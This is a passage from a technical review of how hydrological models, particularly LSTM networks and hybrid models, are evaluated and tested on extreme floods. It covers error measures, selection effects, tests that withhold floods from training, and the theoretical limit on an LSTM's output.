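High-flow bias (FHV) avoids the matching of peaks altogether. HyTEST, a collection of notebooks for evaluating hydrological models, traces it to a 2008 paper by Yilmaz, Gupta and Wagener. To compute it, sort the observed flows from highest to lowest, sort the simulated flows separately, and keep the top 2% of each list. If these contain $H$ values each, then

$$\mathrm{FHV} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} (Q_{\text{sim},h} - Q_{\text{obs},h})}{\sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_{\text{obs},h}}$$

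Sorting removes all information about time. A model that predicts every flood a week late gets a perfect score of zero, and a false flood in May can make up for a missed one in March.

High-flow bias can also miss the flattening that squared error causes. In the earlier example, the best prediction for a one-hour peak of 100 was a bump of 20 that lasted five hours. If the record is 250 hours long, its top 2% is five hours, and the observed and predicted flows in that top 2% both add up to 100. The bias is zero, although the predicted peak is 80% too low. If the record is 50 hours long, the top 2% is one hour, and the same prediction has a bias of −80%.

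In real records, the top 2% of flows consists mostly of ordinary high flows. Ten years of hourly data have 1,752 hours in the top 2%. If the flow is 100 during a three-hour flood and 10 in the rest of those hours, a model that predicts 10 throughout misses the flood completely, but its high-flow bias is only about −1.5%. A bias of −15% in such a record must therefore come largely from ordinary high flows.

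### Percentage error favours low predictions

Predicting zero gives a percentage error of at most 100%, but the error from predicting too high has no upper limit. If a peak turns out to be 20, a prediction of 100 is off by 400%.

Suppose a peak is certain to occur and its height is equally likely to be 20 or 100. The table gives the expected percentage error of four predictions.

| Prediction | Error if the peak is 20 | Error if the peak is 100 | Expected error |
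|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| 60 (the mean) | 200% | 40% | 120% |
| 100 | 400% | 0% | 200% |

Dividing the error by the observed peak gives an error of 1 mm five times as much weight when the peak is 20 mm as when it is 100 mm. The best prediction is then a weighted median, in which each possible peak counts in inverse proportion to its size. With these two possible peaks, predicting the lower one gives by far the smallest average error, and even predicting no flood gives a smaller error than predicting the mean.

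The percentage error of an underprediction cannot exceed 100%, so it also differs little among the largest floods. If a model reaches its maximum prediction of 80 for peaks of 160, 320 and 640, its errors are 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The shortfall grows from 80 to 560, but the percentage error less than doubles. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason their models had similar errors for 50-to-100-year floods and for rarer ones.

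### Why a correct prediction looks too low at observed peaks

Suppose that on each of 1,000 days, given the inputs, there is a 10% chance of a peak discharge of 100 and the discharge is otherwise 0. The conditional mean is 10, so a network that minimises squared error predicts 10 every day. If peaks occur on 100 of the days, the prediction is 90 too low on those days and 10 too high on the other 900, so the errors cancel (100 × 90 = 900 × 10). A score that covers only the observed peaks leaves out the overprediction, so it shows the network as 90% too low even though its predictions are right on average.

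High-flow bias has the same problem, even though the observed and predicted flows are sorted separately. The top 2% here is 20 days. The 20 highest observed flows are all 100 and the 20 highest predictions are all 10, so the bias is −90%.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the effect with supermarket sales. All forecasts in his example are correct on average. Yet every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because no forecast was zero, and the best-selling items were mostly under-forecast. His remedy is to group the cases by the prediction instead of the outcome. For a prediction $\hat{y}$ that equals the conditional mean,

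$$E[y \mid \hat{y}] = \hat{y}, \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad E[\hat{y} \mid y] \neq y$$

The size of the effect depends on how much of the variance the inputs explain. If $\hat{y}$ is the conditional mean, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. A straight line fitted to the predictions as a function of the observed values therefore has the slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

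which is the explained share of the variance. With a share of 75%, a flood 40 mm above the mean gets a prediction of about 30 mm above it. (This is exact for normally distributed data and only a rough guide for floods.) The effect should usually be larger in forecasts than in simulations, because a forecast's inputs leave more of the variance unexplained.

Underprediction at observed peaks is therefore not enough to show that a model is faulty. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own results in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of hybrid hydrological models*, the preprint of the study above. All three models underpredicted the 531 highest peaks in the test data, which came from only 171 catchments. They call this "not necessarily an indication of model deficiencies", because picking the highest flows tends to pick cases in which the river rose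 further than the inputs suggested. The selection effect doesn't rule out faults in the models, and the preprint also describes faults in their structure and possible errors in the rainfall data.

Grouping days by the model's prediction can help separate the two. If discharge averages 15 on the days when a model predicts 10, those predictions are too low. But a model that always predicts the long-term mean also passes this test, so the test should be combined with a score that rewards telling floods from ordinary days. And if a model never predicts more than 80, there are no higher predictions to check.

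### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the observed extremes can also rank a worse forecast first. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows this with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and random noise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it, another always forecasts the overall mean of zero, and a third, the "extremist", always forecasts 2.5 more than the first.

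| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, forecasters have a reason to predict disaster all the time, and honest ones will look incompetent. The effect is strong when outcomes are hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues found that when most of the variation in outcomes is predictable, the informed forecast scores best on the extremes too.

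They found the same distortion in real economic data. When they scored their four models only on the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

A flood researcher who trains several networks and keeps the one with the lowest error at observed peaks may unintentionally choose one that predicts too much water in general. If the error is measured as a percentage, this bias toward high predictions competes with the bias toward low predictions described above. Suppose each day has a 10% chance of a peak, which is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and the flow is otherwise zero. The conditional mean is 6, but predicting 20 every day gives the lowest percentage error at observed peaks. This prediction is more than three times the conditional mean, but only a third of the average peak.

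Choosing cases by the size of the forecast can also mislead. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two teams' rainfall forecasting systems only on hours when at least one forecasts 20 mm or more. If one team sees the other's forecast first, it can forecast exactly 20 mm to include an hour on which it expects to win, even if its honest forecast is lower.

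### Scores that emphasise high values

Lerch and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to include all cases, and that a score can still give more weight to high values. For single-valued forecasts they saw no obvious way to do this, but Taggart later found one. He splits the squared error into two parts, one for values below a threshold $a$ and one for values above it. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the upper part is

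$$S_a(x,y) = \begin{cases} (x-y)^2 & \text{if both are at least } a \\ (y-a)^2 & \text{if only } y \text{ is} \\ (x-a)^2 + 2(x-a)(a-y) & \text{if only } x \text{ is} \\ 0 & \text{if neither is} \end{cases}$$

The third line is the penalty for a false flood. Its second term ensures that no forecast has a lower expected score than the conditional mean. For the river with a 10% chance of a peak of 100, and a threshold of 50, the correct forecast of 10 has an expected score of 0.1 × 50² = 250. A forecast of 100 every day scores 0 when the peak comes but 7,500 on each of the other days, so its expected score is 6,750. A forecast of zero also gets 250, because the upper part of the squared error ignores all differences below the threshold and leaves the lower part to distinguish 0 from 10.

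Forecasts in the form of probabilities allow a finer comparison. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the discharge will be at most $z$. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, is

$$\mathrm{twCRPS} = \int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The indicator is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w(z)$ can be 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Lower scores are better. In the same example, an honest forecast of a 10% chance of a flood has an expected score of 4.5, which is slightly better than the 5 for predicting no flood with certainty and much better than the 45 for predicting a flood with certainty.

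The margin was just as narrow in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the weighted score was 0.018 for the informed forecast, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist one. The extremist forecast was clearly worse, but the other two differed by only 0.001. Without the weighting, those two scored 0.46 and 0.57.

If the threshold is so high that no flood in the test data reaches it, the best score goes to the forecast that gives floods that large the lowest probability. Lerch and colleagues generated samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests more often ranked a normal distribution, which makes extremes far too rare, above a forecast closer to the truth.

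Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that forecasts with very different extremes can have almost equal expected scores under any proper scoring rule (a rule under which an honest forecast has the best expected score), however it is weighted. For example, mixing a distribution with far larger floods into a correct forecast, with a probability of one in a million, hardly changes the expected score, but the largest floods the forecast allows then depend entirely on the added distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) concludes that there is "no gain" in using such scores to judge the behaviour of extremes.

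*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same argument would rule out scores for ordinary quantities such as the variance, which can also change by any amount when a tiny share of another distribution is mixed in. On this view the limit comes from the data, since a score can only test predictions over the range of values that the data cover. The two positions are compatible for most flood research. A score can compare predictions of floods like those in the test record, but it cannot establish whether a model would predict a 1,000-year flood correctly if the record contains nothing close to one.

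### Hits and false alarms

Flood services often need a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether a river will exceed a warning level. Each forecast is then a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct "no". The hit rate is the share of observed floods that the model predicted. The false-alarm ratio is the share of predicted floods that did not happen.

The hit rate and the false-alarm ratio are each easy to improve by making the other worse. Predicting a flood every day gives a hit rate of 100%, and predicting one only when it is nearly certain gives almost no false alarms. *AIFL* (2026), which describes a global forecasting system built on an LSTM, links the reliability of the system's flood predictions to its tendency to underestimate peaks. A low false-alarm ratio can therefore result from underprediction.

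*Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) compares versions of a model that predicts the flooded area on a map. In a severe event, all versions correctly predicted nearly every flooded cell. They differed almost only in how much dry land they wrongly predicted would flood, which hit rates alone would not have shown.

The false-alarm *rate* is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio. *Hapi* (2026), a study of a flood-forecasting network for the United States, defines the rate as the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without a flood. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 days have a flood, and a model predicts eight of the floods and raises 32 false alarms. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is only 0.3%, but its false-alarm ratio is 80%, because 32 of its 40 warnings are wrong.

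Many of these scores become uninformative when floods are very rare. At a place with one flood in the test data, the hit rate can only be 0 or 100%. *Hapi* therefore adds up the counts from all places and days before computing the scores. It also reports a score designed for rare events, but leaves it undefined when the hit rate or the false-alarm rate is 0 or 100%.

Counts of hits and false alarms do not measure the height or timing of predicted peaks. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) reports all four for a model made of decision trees. The model's false-alarm ratio was 0.13, compared with 0.69 for the European flood-warning system EFAS, and its peak heights were more accurate. However, its peaks tended to come late, while those of EFAS were often slightly early.

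### Few floods, short records and uncertain measurements

Even a well-chosen score is unreliable if it is based on only a few floods. The 531 catchments in the study by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues have 34 years of data each, or 18,054 years in total. On average, that many years of data would contain about 180 floods of the 100-year size or larger. These floods are not independent, since one storm can flood several neighbouring catchments. When the team repeated the training from five random starting points, the ranking of the models changed for all three classes of floods above the 25-year level. They concluded that the differences between models in those classes were within the noise.

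The return-period classes are uncertain. If years are independent and the climate is stable, the largest flood in a 34-year record has a true return period between about 12 and 660 years, with 90% probability. Fitting a distribution to the annual peaks narrows this range, but requires an assumption about how the rarest floods are distributed. The classes also depend on the data used. Frame and colleagues estimated return periods from instantaneous peaks and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used daily means, so the two studies assigned different years to training and testing. Some of the floods labelled "100-year" in any such test are probably more common ones.

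The observed peak is itself an estimate. Most gauges record the water level, and hydrologists convert it into discharge with a rating curve fitted to occasional direct measurements of the flow. Few of those measurements come from large floods, so the top of the curve is often an extrapolation. If the true peak was 100 and the curve gives 125, a model that correctly predicts 100 will appear to be 20% too low.

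Picking the highest recorded peaks makes this worse, because it favours floods whose discharge the rating curve overestimated. As with noisy rainfall data, if the measurement errors have half the standard deviation of the true peaks, a peak recorded as 50 mm above the mean was, on average, only 40 mm above it. A model that predicted the true discharge exactly would still appear to underpredict the highest peaks.

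Some measurement errors repeat from flood to flood. For example, if a gauge's rating curve underestimates every high flow by 20%, the training and test data contain the same error. A network can learn to reproduce that error and score well, even though its predictions are too low for the real river. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues mention uncertainty in both discharge and rainfall as a possible cause of errors at extreme peaks, but did not include it in their analysis.

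## Tests that keep the largest floods out of training

Hydrologists have long suspected that models fitted purely to data fail when a flood exceeds everything they were trained on. A conceptual model contains a water balance, so if rainfall doubles, the extra water has to go somewhere, and some of it reaches the river. A neural network has only a learned relation between weather and discharge, and nothing forces its predicted discharge to keep rising with rainfall beyond the range of its training examples.

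Frame and colleagues trace this suspicion to experiments on shallow neural networks (those with few layers) by Cameron and colleagues in 2002 and by Gaume and Gosset in 2003. Todini wrote in a 2007 review that modellers who start from physical processes had "no confidence in the capabilities of data-driven models' outputs", while modellers with an engineering background claimed that such models forecast better. Hydrologists kept citing the early experiments after LSTMs had replaced shallow networks, although nobody had repeated them on LSTMs. By 2019 there was some evidence against this suspicion, because an LSTM trained on many catchments had predicted discharge in catchments outside its training data better than conceptual models calibrated on those catchments' own records.

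### Four models in 498 catchments

Frame and colleagues tested the belief in 498 catchments from CAMELS-US, none larger than 2,000 square kilometres. They split each river's record into water years, which run from October to September. They trained the LSTM on years whose highest flow was at most a 5-year flood and tested it on years between 1996 and 2014 with a larger flood. Because the LSTM reads 365 days of weather before each prediction, they also removed the year before each high-flood year from the training data.

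They compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM that conserves water, the Sacramento model and the US National Water Model. The Sacramento model had the same training years as the two LSTMs, but the team calibrated it separately for each catchment. The restriction did not apply to the National Water Model, because the US weather and ocean agency NOAA had already calibrated it on the years 2009 to 2013, including any large floods. Those years are in the test period, so the calibration data may contain some of the test floods.

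The table gives the median scores for the years with large floods. Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed discharge, and α is the ratio of the predicted to the observed standard deviation.

| Model | NSE | $r$ | α | High-flow bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.82 | −17.4% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.77 | −24.1% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −31.1% |
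| National Water Model | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.79 | −20.4% |

All four models underpredicted the highest flows, and the LSTM was the least biased. It also predicted the timing of peaks most accurately, with a typical error of 0.36 days, compared with 0.62 for the National Water Model and 0.72 for the Sacramento model.

The LSTM's NSE of 0.81 is higher than the 0.71 it reached in an ordinary test over all years from 1996 to 2014. NSE compares a model's squared error with the squared error of always predicting the mean discharge. Discharge varies more in a year with a large flood, so predicting the mean gives a larger error, and the same model error lowers the NSE less. The higher NSE therefore doesn't mean that large floods are easier to predict.

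The team also computed the absolute percentage error of each year's highest flow. On average, this error was much larger for the withheld floods than for floods of the sizes included in training, and it grew fastest in the Sacramento model. The LSTM had the lowest average error for floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years and above 100 years. The National Water Model did slightly better for those of 25 to 50 years and 50 to 100 years. When the team instead trained the networks on an ordinary run of consecutive years, the LSTM had the lowest error in every class.

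Of the 7,589 catchment-years in the test period, only 91 had a flood between the 50-year and 100-year levels, and 84 had a larger one. If the return periods are right, about 76 should exceed the 100-year level, so the labels are plausible on average. With so few cases, many of them from the same storms, a slight lead for one model is weak evidence that it predicts these floods better.

Frame and colleagues concluded that the old belief was wrong. Their results support this in relative terms, since the LSTM predicted unfamiliar floods at least as well as the models hydrologists had trusted more, but a high-flow bias of −17% is still a large error.

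### How much of the shortfall comes from withholding floods

The National Water Model is a rough control for this experiment. Its simulation was already finished, so the test on all years and the test on high-flood years used the same predictions. Any difference between its two results comes from which years were chosen and how they were scored.

| Model | α, all years 1996–2014 | α, high-flood years | High-flow bias, all years | High-flow bias, high-flood years |
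|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 0.94 | 0.82 | −7.2% | −17.4% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.87 | 0.77 | −13.1% | −24.1% |
| Sacramento model | 0.83 | 0.70 | −15.6% | −31.1% |
| National Water Model | 0.85 | 0.79 | −13.0% | −20.4% |

The National Water Model's bias grew by 7.4 percentage points, although no floods had been withheld from it. This is the selection effect from the previous section, in which any imperfect model looks too low in years chosen for their high observed flows. The LSTM's bias grew by 10.2 points and the Sacramento model's by 15.5. If the choice of years affected all models equally, withholding the floods added about 3 points to the LSTM's bias and about 8 to the Sacramento model's. The true effect on the LSTM is probably somewhat larger, because selection should add less bias to a more accurate model. Still, withholding the floods seems to have increased the conceptual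 model's bias more than the network's, contrary to the old belief.

High-flow bias also varies between ordinary test periods. When Frame and colleagues trained the same kind of LSTM on 1999 to 2008 and tested it on 1989 to 1999, its bias was −18.0%, slightly worse than in the test with withheld floods. They call the measure volatile. The −17.4% in the first table is therefore a poor estimate of how much extrapolation worsens the bias.

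For a given correlation $r$, squared error is lowest when α = $r$. In the high-flood years, α was below $r$ in all four models, by 0.09 in the LSTM and 0.06 in the National Water Model. Over all years from 1996 to 2014, α was above $r$ in all four, with the largest gap in the LSTM (α = 0.94, $r$ = 0.86). One reason α differed from $r$ in both cases is that it also depends on the weather of the test years. A test period with few large floods has a small observed standard deviation, which raises α, and choosing years with large floods lowers it.

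So the low α in high-flood years shows that the predictions varied too little, but it doesn't show that the missing training floods caused this. The low variability also has little effect on the NSE, because by the formula derived earlier, the gap between α and $r$ lowers the LSTM's score by only 0.09², or about 0.008.

### Why conserving water did not raise the peaks

The mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt and colleagues developed in 2021, treats its memory cells as water stores. At each step it distributes the day's rain $x_t$, in millimetres, among the cells and reshuffles the water already in them:

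$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t$$

The entries of $i_t$ add up to 1, as does each column of the matrix $R_t$, so no water appears or disappears in the first equation. The output gate $o_t$ then splits each cell's water into a part that leaves and a part that stays. The predicted discharge is the sum of the outflows from every cell except the "trash cell", whose outflow represents evaporation and other losses.

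Suppose the cells hold 30 mm of water and 50 mm of rain falls, for a total of 80 mm. If every output gate is 0.5, 40 mm leaves and 40 mm stays. If the trash cell held 10 of the 80 mm, 5 mm of the outflow comes from it and isn't counted as discharge, so the predicted discharge is 35 mm.

Frame and colleagues expected the mass-conserving LSTM to help with unusually heavy rain because it has to store or release the excess water, which an ordinary LSTM can lose. To their surprise, it underpredicted high flows more, with a bias of −24.1% compared with −17.4% for the ordinary LSTM. They point out that a constraint can only narrow the set of functions a network could learn. It improves predictions only if it makes a good function easier to find in training.

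Errors in the rainfall data are another likely reason. If 80 mm falls but the data show 50 mm, the mass-conserving network can release no more than 50 mm plus whatever water it has stored. An ordinary LSTM can learn that the rainfall data for certain catchments or storms tend to be too low, and predict more water than the data contain. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues make the same point about hybrid models, which also conserve water.

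The mass-conserving LSTM still did much better than the Sacramento model, although both must conserve water. Frame and colleagues infer that the fixed equations of classical models cause larger errors than the rainfall data do. Part of the gap could also come from training, since the network was trained on all the catchments together and the Sacramento model was fitted to one at a time.

### The same test with a hybrid model

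Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the experiment in 531 catchments and added a hybrid model. In it, an LSTM sets 210 parameters for 16 parallel copies of HBV, and the model averages their discharges. Two parameters in each copy can change from day to day. The researchers compared the hybrid with plain HBV, calibrated separately for each catchment, and with the median prediction of five LSTMs. They used 9,489 catchment-years for training, 3,429 for testing and 5,136 as buffers between the two, so the models trained on little more than half of the record.

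Over the whole test period, the LSTM had the highest median NSE, at 0.75, followed by the hybrid at 0.71 and HBV at 0.64. The three were much closer at the 17,580 observed peaks, where the LSTM's median error was slightly lower than the others'. For the rarest floods, the errors of all three approached 60%. An underprediction of that size would put a peak of 100 mm per day at about 40, which is of little use for judging whether a levee will hold.

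In the three rarest classes, the models' ranking changed with the random starting point. The hybrid had the lower median error in seven comparisons and the LSTM in three, with four ties. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the hybrid would win at least seven of the ten untied comparisons about 17% of the time.

The models differed more clearly on the 531 highest peaks, which all three underpredicted. HBV and the hybrid predicted higher peaks than the LSTM, and more of their errors were small. The LSTM never predicted more than 78.9 mm per day, just below the ceiling of 83.9 set by its trained parameters (derived in the next section). For a flood of 200 mm per day, this ceiling alone causes an error of at least 58%, but fewer than 3% of the 531 peaks were between 200 and 400 mm per day. The ceiling mattered most in the wet Pacific Northwest, where seven of the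 ten catchments with the highest errors had floods above it.

HBV and the hybrid have no such ceiling, but their predictions were too low for other reasons. In HBV, all water passes through stores that release a fixed share of their content each day. If 100 mm enters an empty store that releases 40% a day, the outflow is 40 mm on the first day, 24 on the second and about 14 on the third. The total is right, but if the real river carried most of that water on the first day, the predicted peak is far too low. The stores flatten narrow peaks even without a neural network or uncertain timing. In two of the four extreme floods that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined closely, the rainfall input was enough to produce the flood, but the simulated peak was much too low. The hybrid's network can adjust a parameter that controls how much rain passes to the lower stores, but during intense storms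 this parameter reached the limit of its permitted range.

In the other two floods, both in Oregon, more water flowed out of the river than was recorded as rainfall. Either the data missed some of the rain, or melting snow supplied the extra water and HBV's snow equations failed to reproduce the melt.

HBV's structure also fits the regional pattern. In the dry central United States, where short, intense rain tends to run straight off the surface, the LSTM usually had the lower errors.

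### The disagreement over hybrid models

Song, Sawadekar and colleagues, who develop hybrids, reached a more favourable conclusion about them. In *Improving Physics-informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (2024), they found that their hybrids predicted floods larger than those in the training data better than an LSTM did. The journal version, *Physics-informed, Differentiable hydrologic models for capturing unseen extreme events* (2026), reports that the newer of two hybrids beat the LSTM by 0.06 in median NSE and had lower peak errors in 80% of the floods at or above the 50-year level. That advantage is consistent, but it could be small in each flood.

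The group attributes the result to mass conservation and to outflow that depends on the amount of water stored. Frame, a co-author of this study, had found that mass conservation made an LSTM worse, so if the group's explanation is right, most of the benefit should come from the storage equations. But the hybrid of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues has both features and only matched the LSTM.

The two groups argued publicly about the reasons while the paper by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues was under review. Chaopeng Shen, a co-author of the Song study, objected that their test was too easy for the LSTM because its training data included years after the test floods. His group had trained on the years from 1995 to 2014, leaving out those with large floods, and tested on the unbroken period from 1980 to 1995. He reported that the LSTM did comparatively worse in that test. Acuña Espinoza replied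 in *Response to CC1* (2024) that a year-long buffer separates training years from test years, and that low flows in 1999 and 2003 would not help a model predict an extreme flood in 2001.

Shen also called it unfair to compare five LSTMs with one hybrid. An ensemble usually improves the NSE, but it may help less at the peaks, because taking the median can remove a peak if the networks disagree about its timing.

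Acuña Espinoza in turn found two differences in the code Shen's group shared. The code scaled the input data with averages from the whole record, including the test years, and ran the hybrid on weather from test years during training. Neither step gave the hybrid any discharge data from the test years, so these differences probably don't explain much.

Shen's version of the hybrid had median errors of 51% for floods with return periods of 25 to 50 years and 55% for those above 100 years. According to *Response to CC1*, one of the five LSTMs came close, with 51% and 56%. Acuña Espinoza accepted that the two versions of the hybrid seemed to differ, but only for floods between 50 and 100 years. Shen's group then trained its version from five random starting points, and each time it had lower errors than the LSTM in all three of the rarest classes, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

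Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues found that the choice of loss function affected their newer hybrid more than it affected the LSTM, so two groups with similar equations can get different results. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) used information theory to measure what each part of such hybrids contributes, and found that most of the performance came from the network and very little from the physical constraints. Bohl and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions…*, favour hybrids over both process-based models and neural networks alone, but for extrapolation to warmer climates rather than to larger floods. For rare floods, a well-trained hybrid probably has a small advantage over an LSTM, but both still predict peaks that are far too low.

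### Large for one river, ordinary for the network

Both large American tests withheld floods that were large for their own river. A rare flood in a dry catchment can be an ordinary flow in a wet one, so some of the withheld floods were probably within the range of flows in the training data, which came from hundreds of rivers. To predict such a flood, the network has to apply what it learned in one catchment to another, which is easier than predicting a flow larger than any in the training data.

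The measure used to sort the years also matters. Frame and colleagues sorted them by instantaneous peak, so a severe two-hour flood in a small catchment can put a year in the test set even if the year's highest daily mean flow is unremarkable. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting by daily means, but this ignores how high the river rose within the day.

Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Observed Extremes*, ran a stricter version of the test in 416 catchments from LamaH-CE. They trained a separate LSTM for each catchment, so no network could learn about large floods from another river. They withheld from training every year with a flood above the 10-year level, about three years per catchment, and compared the LSTMs with three conceptual models. They also built hybrids of a different type, in which the LSTM receives the amounts of water in a conceptual model's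 stores as additional inputs and predicts discharge directly. The table shows the median error in peak height for four of their seven models.

| Model | Floods in the training data | Withheld floods |
|---|---:|---:|
| HBV | −50.6% | −65.6% |
| GR4J, a conceptual model with four parameters | −41.0% | −54.3% |
| LSTM | −42.8% | −59.7% |
| LSTM with HBV's stores as inputs | −35.6% | −55.0% |

When trained without data from other rivers, the LSTM no longer outperformed conceptual models on the withheld peaks, where GR4J had the smallest median error of the seven models. For most withheld floods, the LSTM and the hybrids predicted peaks no higher than the largest flow in their training data. Early critics had predicted this failure, and it is consistent with the argument for training on many catchments together.

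In the first column, the LSTM's peaks were 43% too low even for floods in its own training data. A lack of larger floods in training cannot explain that error, which must come from the causes discussed earlier, such as squared error under uncertainty, noisy rainfall data and the rarity of peaks. For withheld floods, the underprediction was 17 percentage points greater. Some of that increase would occur even without extrapolation, because the withheld floods are also the highest observed ones and come from years outside the training data.

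The conference abstract *Evaluating the extrapolation capability of deep learning in rainfall-runoff* (Junsei, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. An LSTM captured peaks up to 250.1% above the highest discharge in its training and validation data, or about three and a half times that discharge. The study separated the data at thresholds between the 90th and the 99th percentile of flow. A river exceeds its 90th percentile on about 36 days a year, so at the lowest threshold many of the withheld flows would be ordinary high water. The abstract doesn't state which threshold produced the 250.1% figure. This preliminary best case shows that an LSTM can exceed its training maximum by a wide margin, but not how often it does so or how accurate it is on rare floods.

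Conditions other than floods can also fall outside a model's training range. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical tests for hydrological models, used artificial weather to test a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM. The network passed five of 11 tests and failed all those with inputs outside its training conditions. For example, it still simulated a steady river flow after two years without rain. At least one failure was narrow: runoff fell by 0.088 for each unit of additional evaporative demand, and the test required 0.10. The inputs also described an average, made-up catchment, which may have been unlike those in the training data.

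### Results with the large floods left in

These tests withhold records of the largest floods, which any flood service would keep. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues call their design a stress test and advise training on all available data in practice. Withholding floods also lowers the highest flow an LSTM can predict, so these tests may exaggerate its disadvantage against hybrids.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues split their data by date rather than by flood size, training on 1991 to 2003 and testing on 2009 to 2018, with hourly data from 492 American catchments. For floods above the 100-year level, the multi-timescale LSTM had a peak error of 59.4% and a median timing error of 5.5 hours. They measured the highest simulated flow within 24 hours of the observed peak, so being a few hours late did not make a peak count as too low. Large errors at rare floods therefore do not depend on withholding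 such floods from training.

Their hybrid reduced the peak error by 34%, to about 39%, and the timing error to three hours. However, the LSTM received one average rainfall value per catchment, while the hybrid received separate values for each of 27,177 small sub-basins. Some of the improvement may come from the more detailed rainfall data.

A comparison between two versions of the hybrid avoids this problem. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had suggested that HBV needed a faster path from rain to river. Yang and colleagues added one, including a rule that sends rain straight into the river when it falls faster than the soil can absorb it. Peak errors fell in every return-period class, and fell most for sharp floods in small, dry catchments. The median NSE rose only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.710.

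In the same study, the hourly hybrid's median error for hourly peaks above 1 mm per hour was 36 to 42% lower than that of a daily version whose value the team repeated for all 24 hours. The daily experiments of Frame, Acuña Espinoza and Guan could not measure this part of the error. All these tests were simulations, so their results do not include weather forecast errors.

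## The upper limit on an LSTM's output and its response to artificial storms

In the withheld-flood test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the LSTM never predicted more than 78.9 mm per day, although a few of the observed floods were more than twice as large. Every LSTM with a linear output layer has an upper limit on its output, which researchers can calculate from the trained parameters. They can also feed the network artificial storms to see how close its predictions come to that limit.

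### The theoretical prediction limit

The output layer computes $\hat{y} = b + \sum_k w_k h_k$. Each hidden value $h_k$ is an output gate (between 0 and 1) times a hyperbolic tangent (between −1 and 1), so it also lies between −1 and 1, and no term $w_k h_k$ can exceed the absolute value of its weight. Adding up the terms gives

$$\hat{y} < b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

Developers usually train the network on normalized discharge, from which they have subtracted the mean μ and which they have divided by the standard deviation $s$. In millimetres per day, the limit is then

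$$Q_{\max} = \mu + s\,\Big(b + \sum_k |w_k|\Big)$$

For example, if a network has three memory cells, output weights of 4, −3 and 2, and a constant of 0.5, its normalized output cannot exceed 4 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 9.5, or 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is 2 mm per day and the standard deviation is 3 mm per day, the limit is 2 + 3 × 9.5 = 30.5 mm per day. The output comes close to this limit only when the first and third hidden values are near 1 and the second is near −1 in the same time step.

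Kratzert and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix and call the result the theoretical prediction limit. The weights are fixed after training, so no amount of rain can raise the limit. It is the same for every catchment the network covers, wet or dry, because they all share one output layer. Adding more layers after the hidden state could raise the limit considerably but would not remove it, since any continuous function of values between −1 and 1 has a maximum.

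### Training on one river or on many

Kratzert and colleagues compared LSTMs trained on 531 American catchments together with LSTMs trained on each catchment alone, using daily data from 1999 to 2008. In the test years, 1989 to 1999, only 10 observed flows exceeded the upper limit of the jointly trained network, while more than 6,000 exceeded the limit of the network trained on that catchment alone. That is about 12 days per catchment in ten years, so the single-catchment networks were certain to predict some of the largest floods too low.

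The difference arises because training enlarges the output weights only as far as needed to fit the training flows. A single wet catchment with large floods can increase the weights, which raises the upper limit for all the other catchments too.

Part of the difference may come from network size. The separate networks had 8, 16 or 32 memory cells, whichever worked best in a validation period, while the joint network had 256. More cells mean more terms in the sum of weights. The Swiss results below include a comparison between networks of equal size.

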